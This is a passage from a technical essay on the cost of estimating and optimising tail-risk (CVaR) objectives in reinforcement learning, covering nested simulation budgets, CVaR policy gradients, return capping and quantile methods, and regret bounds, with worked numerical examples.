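With plenty of data, though, an agent with the model-tail objective would take the short route, because it would know the crash probability and the route is better on average. A total-return agent with a small enough ε would keep refusing, as the credal agent does, but the same ε would set its caution about both crashes and limited data. The experiment doesn't show whether the credal agent is too cautious, because the short route was dangerous in every test and an agent that always took the detour would also have had no crashes.

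## What it costs to estimate and optimise a tail

Most of the worked examples so far have used two or three models with known expected returns. An agent with a continuous posterior and a simulator has to draw models from the posterior, run rollouts in each one and estimate the tail from the results. If it is also choosing a policy, it has to repeat this after every policy change. Few of its samples land in the tail, and luck in the rollouts makes some models look worse than they are. Training on the tail can also discard episodes the agent needs to learn from. An agent that learns in the real environment also suffers the consequences of its mistakes there.

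### Few models in the tail

Suppose the agent can calculate a policy's expected return exactly under any model. It draws N models and averages the worst εN results. Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, give the variance of this estimate for large N. Turned from losses to rewards, it is

Var[ (v − X)⁺ ] / (ε²N)

where X is the policy's expected return under a random model and v is the ε-quantile of X. If X has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the standard error is 1/√N at ε = 1, 1.93/√N at ε = 0.1 and 4.59/√N at ε = 0.01. A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 100, 371 or 2,105 models.

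The number of models grows more slowly than 1/ε here because the worst outcomes of a normal distribution lie close together. Rare disasters are much harder to estimate. Suppose the expected return is −1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so the CVaR at ε = 0.01 is −100. A sample of 1,000 models contains no disaster 37 per cent of the time. In those cases, the agent estimates both the CVaR and its standard error as 0.

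The estimate is also too high on average. In the threshold form, the sample's CVaR is the maximum, over all thresholds z, of z minus 1/ε times the sample's average shortfall below z. This quantity is unbiased for any fixed z, but the agent picks the z that maximises it in its own sample, and the result is at least as high as the value at the true VaR. The k-of-N game is optimistic for the same reason.

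For a normal distribution, this bias is about 2.6/N at ε = 0.1 and 19/N at ε = 0.01, so it soon becomes much smaller than the standard error as N grows, but it matters in very small samples. For example, the agent in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* uses the worst of ten sampled models at ε = 0.1. The worst of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, while the CVaR is 1.75 below.

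Choosing a policy on the same sample adds a second maximisation, usually with a larger bias than the first. Suppose 1,000 policies have the same true CVaR, and the agent compares them at ε = 0.1 using 100 models. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.19. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest estimate is about 0.65 above the true CVaR. Errors on a shared sample of models are usually correlated, which reduces the bias, but training a neural network searches through far more than 1,000 policies.

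Testing the chosen policy on newly drawn models removes this second bias. If the agent also keeps the threshold z from the old sample, the new estimate is conservative, because a fixed z can make it too low on average but not too high.

### Luck within models

The agent has to estimate each model's expected return from simulated rollouts. Suppose it averages the returns from M rollouts in each of N models and ranks the models by these averages. Errors in models that are clearly in the tail mostly cancel out, and errors in models far above the threshold have no effect. Near the threshold, however, some models enter the tail because their averages are too low, and others leave it because their averages are too high. The estimated CVaR is therefore too low, and drawing more models does not correct this bias.

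For example, let expected returns vary across models with standard deviation 1, and let single rollouts vary around their model's expected return with standard deviation 3, both normally. The average of M rollouts has variance 9/M around the expected return, so the averages vary across models with standard deviation √(1 + 9/M). As the number of models grows, the estimate at ε = 0.1 therefore tends to 1.75 · √(1 + 9/M) below the mean:

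| Rollouts per model | Estimated CVaR, distance below the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.55 |
| 9 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 1.83 |
| Exact expected returns | 1.75 |

The estimate from one rollout per model is the total-return value, as in EPOpt's ranking of single episodes.

This problem gets worse as the agent learns, because data narrow the posterior but don't change the randomness within each model. Suppose the standard deviation across models falls from 1 to 0.1. The true CVaR is then 0.18 below the mean, but an estimate from 100 rollouts per model is 0.55 below, about three times as far. An agent that knows its environment well can therefore appear to face a lot of model uncertainty. Methods that calculate expected returns exactly, such as the linear program of Brown and colleagues, avoid this error.

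### Dividing a budget between models and rollouts

Financial risk managers face the same problem. To estimate how much a bank could lose, they draw many possible market conditions and simulate the value of the bank's portfolio under each. In *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, Gordy and Juneja (2008) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between these two steps. They showed that a fairly small number of simulations under each market condition can be enough, especially for a portfolio with many positions, whose pricing errors partly cancel out. Practitioners had widely assumed that nested simulation would take too long.

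For large M, the bias in CVaR is about −c/M, where

c = f(v) · τ² / (2ε)

Here f(v) is the density of expected returns at the threshold, and τ² is the variance of a single rollout in models near the threshold. In the example above, c is 7.9. Gordy and Juneja's printed formula omits the factor 1/ε, which understates the bias by a factor of ten at ε = 0.1. The version by Zhu and colleagues includes it.

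Let σ² be N times the variance of the estimate, which is 3.7 in the example. With a budget of B rollouts, N is B/M, and the mean squared error is about

σ²M/B + c²/M²

This is smallest when M = (2c²B/σ²)^(1/3). The number of rollouts per model should grow as the cube root of the budget, and the number of models as its two-thirds power, which is Gordy and Juneja's result. With 10,000 rollouts, the agent should run about 70 in each of 144 models, and with a million, about 320 in each of 3,100.

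The typical error falls only as the cube root of the budget, so halving it takes eight times as many rollouts, compared with four times as many for a mean. Zhu and colleagues tested the approach on an example at ε = 0.05 in which the noise was as large as the spread between models. With a budget of about 10,000 samples, the best split was 824 models with 13 samples each, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extended up to 0.25 from the estimate. With a budget a thousand times as large, about 10 million, the best split was 82,429 models with 122 samples each, and the distance fell to 0.025.

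Running the same number of rollouts in every model is wasteful, because a model far above the threshold needs only a few. Gordy and Juneja propose adjusting the number as results come in, and using a jackknife to correct the bias. In a simple version of the jackknife, the agent calculates the CVaR from all the rollouts, then again from each half of every model's rollouts. Halving the number of rollouts roughly doubles the bias, so twice the full estimate minus the average of the half estimates removes most of it. In the example, 100 rollouts per model give 1.832 below the mean and 50 give 1.906, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 1.832 − 1.906 = 1.758, close to the true value of 1.755.

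### The gradient of a tail

To improve a policy, the agent also needs to know how its CVaR changes with the policy's parameters. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a formula that works with simulated episodes. Let f(r) be the density of the return R under the current policy, and let v be its ε-quantile. The probability below v is ε whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero:

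∫_{−∞}^v ∇f(r) dr + f(v) · ∇v = 0

CVaR is 1/ε times the integral of r · f(r) up to v, so its gradient is

(1/ε) · [ ∫_{−∞}^v r ∇f(r) dr + v · f(v) · ∇v ]

The first equation gives f(v) · ∇v as minus the integral of ∇f. Substituting this, and writing ∇f as f · ∇log f, gives

∇CVaR_ε(R) = E[ (R − v) · ∇log f(R) | R ≤ v ]

The policy affects an episode only through the choice of actions, so the agent can replace ∇log f with the sum of ∇log π(a | s) over the steps. It runs N rollouts, keeps those with returns at or below the estimated quantile v, and weights each by R − v. This weighting is why the quantile is the correct baseline in the earlier gambling example.

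Since R − v is never positive for the kept rollouts, each update makes their actions less likely. Good actions become more likely only because the probabilities must sum to 1. Tamar and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient converges to the true one, with a bias that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They trained a Tetris player at ε = 0.05 under rules that gave large bonuses for clearing several lines at once. The player had a somewhat lower average score but a better tail, mostly because it avoided deep gaps that help only if the right piece arrives.

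### Discarded episodes and missing signals

At ε = 0.1, EPOpt's updates used only 24 of 240 rollouts. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that drawing episodes directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 1/ε. Tamar and colleagues used 200 rollouts per update at ε = 0.01, so only two would normally be in the tail. Importance sampling, which draws bad episodes more often, made their training more than twice as fast.

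The gradient is zero when more than a share ε of episodes tie for the lowest return, because every kept rollout then has R = v and a weight of zero. This happened to the standard method in Greenberg and colleagues' test maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The short route passes a guard post that is occupied a fifth of the time, and meeting the guard deducts another 32 points on average. The long route avoids the post. During training at ε = 0.05, up to 90 per cent of episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal, and all of these scored −32.

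The agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these were among the worst 5 per cent, so the updates never used them. This blindness to success also affected EPOpt early in training. Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches make the blindness harder to escape. With 400 episodes per batch and a quarter of episodes tied for the lowest return, the agent has less than one chance in ten million of escaping within a million updates.

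The remedy, CeSoR, starts training at ε = 1 and gradually lowers ε to its target over the first 80 per cent of training. It also makes difficult conditions, such as a guard that imposes a large penalty, more common during training, using the cross-entropy sampler that RoML later applied to tasks. In the maze, the agent remained blind to success with the sampler alone and took the short route with the gradual schedule alone, but found the long route when the two were combined.

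In a second task, a car follows an erratic driver who occasionally brakes hard. With ε = 0.01, CeSoR's average loss over the worst 1 per cent of episodes was 28 per cent lower than that of the standard methods. The ordinary CVaR gradient did worse on this measure than a method that ignored risk. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the ordinary CVaR gradient learned to run eight servers all the time, while CeSoR ran five and added more at peak times. CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, which a simulator usually allows.

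### Capping returns and adding quantiles

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode and replaces its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. The paper proves that if C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR. This is the threshold method with z fixed at C, because the shortfall (C − R)⁺ equals C − min(R, C). Since this VaR is not known in advance, the algorithm moves C towards the current policy's VaR after each update and keeps it at or above a chosen minimum.

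If the cap C equals the current VaR, the update has the same average direction as the CVaR gradient. Using all the episodes helps because it lets the algorithm subtract an ordinary learned baseline. Episodes above the cap then count as successes, and their actions become more likely. The minimum cap prevents the gradient from vanishing when most episodes tie for the lowest return.

In a harder version of the maze at ε = 0.05, all six runs with return capping found the safe route. CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO only to the worst episodes, found it in two of six runs, and the ordinary CVaR gradient never reached the goal. In another maze at ε = 0.2, return capping took about half as many steps as CVaR-PPO. On a version of Rigter and colleagues' road network, the two methods performed about equally, except that two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs failed completely.

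The choice of minimum cap made a large difference in the mazes. Setting it to the theoretically correct value worked worst, because the agent found the short route first and stayed with it. With a low minimum, route length did not matter at first, so the agent explored more. In a landing task, the best minimum required training a risk-neutral policy first, which took 400,000 extra steps.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below ε. Unlike CVaR, a quantile of the return has a recursion over states, which lets the algorithm learn from every transition. The algorithm adds a gradient for these quantiles to the CVaR gradient. Each update used 20 episodes, so only two were in the tail at ε = 0.1. In a maze, the algorithm quickly settled on the safe route, while return capping did so in only some runs and the ordinary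 CVaR gradient failed. In a landing task at ε = 0.2, it was the only method that learned to land on the safe side nearly every time.

The comparison may understate how well return capping performs, because its maze experiment used the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues found to be the worst setting in their own mazes. There is also no proof that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

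These methods optimise the tail of the return. Return capping would be much less useful for the model-tail objective, where the cap would apply to the expected return under each model. The policy cannot change a model's probability, so a model above the cap would contribute nothing to the gradient, and the agent would again discard most of its rollouts. But it would still use every rollout from the models in the tail, including the successful ones, so blindness to success is less of a problem.

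The agent still needs several rollouts per model to identify the tail. *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) estimates the gradient of CVaR over a posterior this way, and proves that the estimate converges to the true gradient as the number of samples grows.

### The tail of regret

In October 2026, *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* gave upper and lower bounds on the tail of regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns. The agent plays K episodes of H steps in an environment drawn from a prior, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The bounds concern the total regret over the K episodes, averaged over the worst ε share of cases, for the best algorithm under the most difficult prior. Up to other logarithmic factors, they grow as follows:

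| Bound | Growth | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | H · √(SAK) · ln(1/ε) | K large |
| Lower | H · √(AK · ln(1/(4ε))) | ε below 1/4 |

The upper bound comes from UCBVI-BF, an algorithm that adds exploration bonuses and uses no prior. The lower bound comes from a three-state problem in which one first action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state. For a fixed number of states, the bounds differ in their dependence on the tail by a factor of √ln(1/ε).

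Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 nearly doubles the lower bound when K is large. It raises the upper bound by less than a tenth, because ln(1/ε) is a small part of a larger logarithm. But the upper bound's constants are so large that, with three states, two actions and ten steps, it falls below the largest possible regret only after about 1.5 billion episodes.

These results bound the tail of regret, not the tail of return. An agent can have low regret and still do very badly, since regret is zero in an environment where every policy earns nothing. Regret also compares the agent with the policy that has the best average return in the true environment, so an agent that gives up average return for safety has regret even when it does what its designer wants. The bounds therefore do not show how many episodes an agent needs to learn a good policy under the model-tail or total-return objective.

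### A budget for two tail fractions

Suppose a designer wants to estimate one policy's CVaR with a typical error of 0.1, in the example where expected returns have standard deviation 1 across models and single rollouts have standard deviation 3 within them. The table shows the approximate number of samples needed:

| Quantity to estimate | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-tail value, exact expected returns (models) | 100 | 370 | 2,100 |
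| Total-return value (rollouts) | 1,000 | 3,700 | 21,000 |
| Model-tail value from rollouts (rollouts) | 1,000 | 80,000 | 680,000 |

In the last row, the best division is about 590 models with 135 rollouts each at ε = 0.1, and 3,300 models with 205 rollouts each at ε = 0.01. Estimating the model-tail value takes 20 to 30 times as many rollouts as estimating the total-return value, because the total-return objective includes chance within models and the designer does not have to average it out. The lower rollout count makes it tempting to rank single episodes even when the stated aim is a tail over models.

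Checking a policy can take more simulation than training it. Suppose training takes 200 updates, each using the worst 24 rollouts of its batch. Training then takes 48,000 rollouts at ε = 0.1 and 480,000 at ε = 0.01. In both cases, estimating the final policy's model-tail value takes more rollouts than that.

A trained neural network can run 80,000 rollouts quickly, but a tree search plans again at every step. RA-BAMCP took more than 200 seconds per episode on the road network, so 80,000 episodes would take about six months on one machine.
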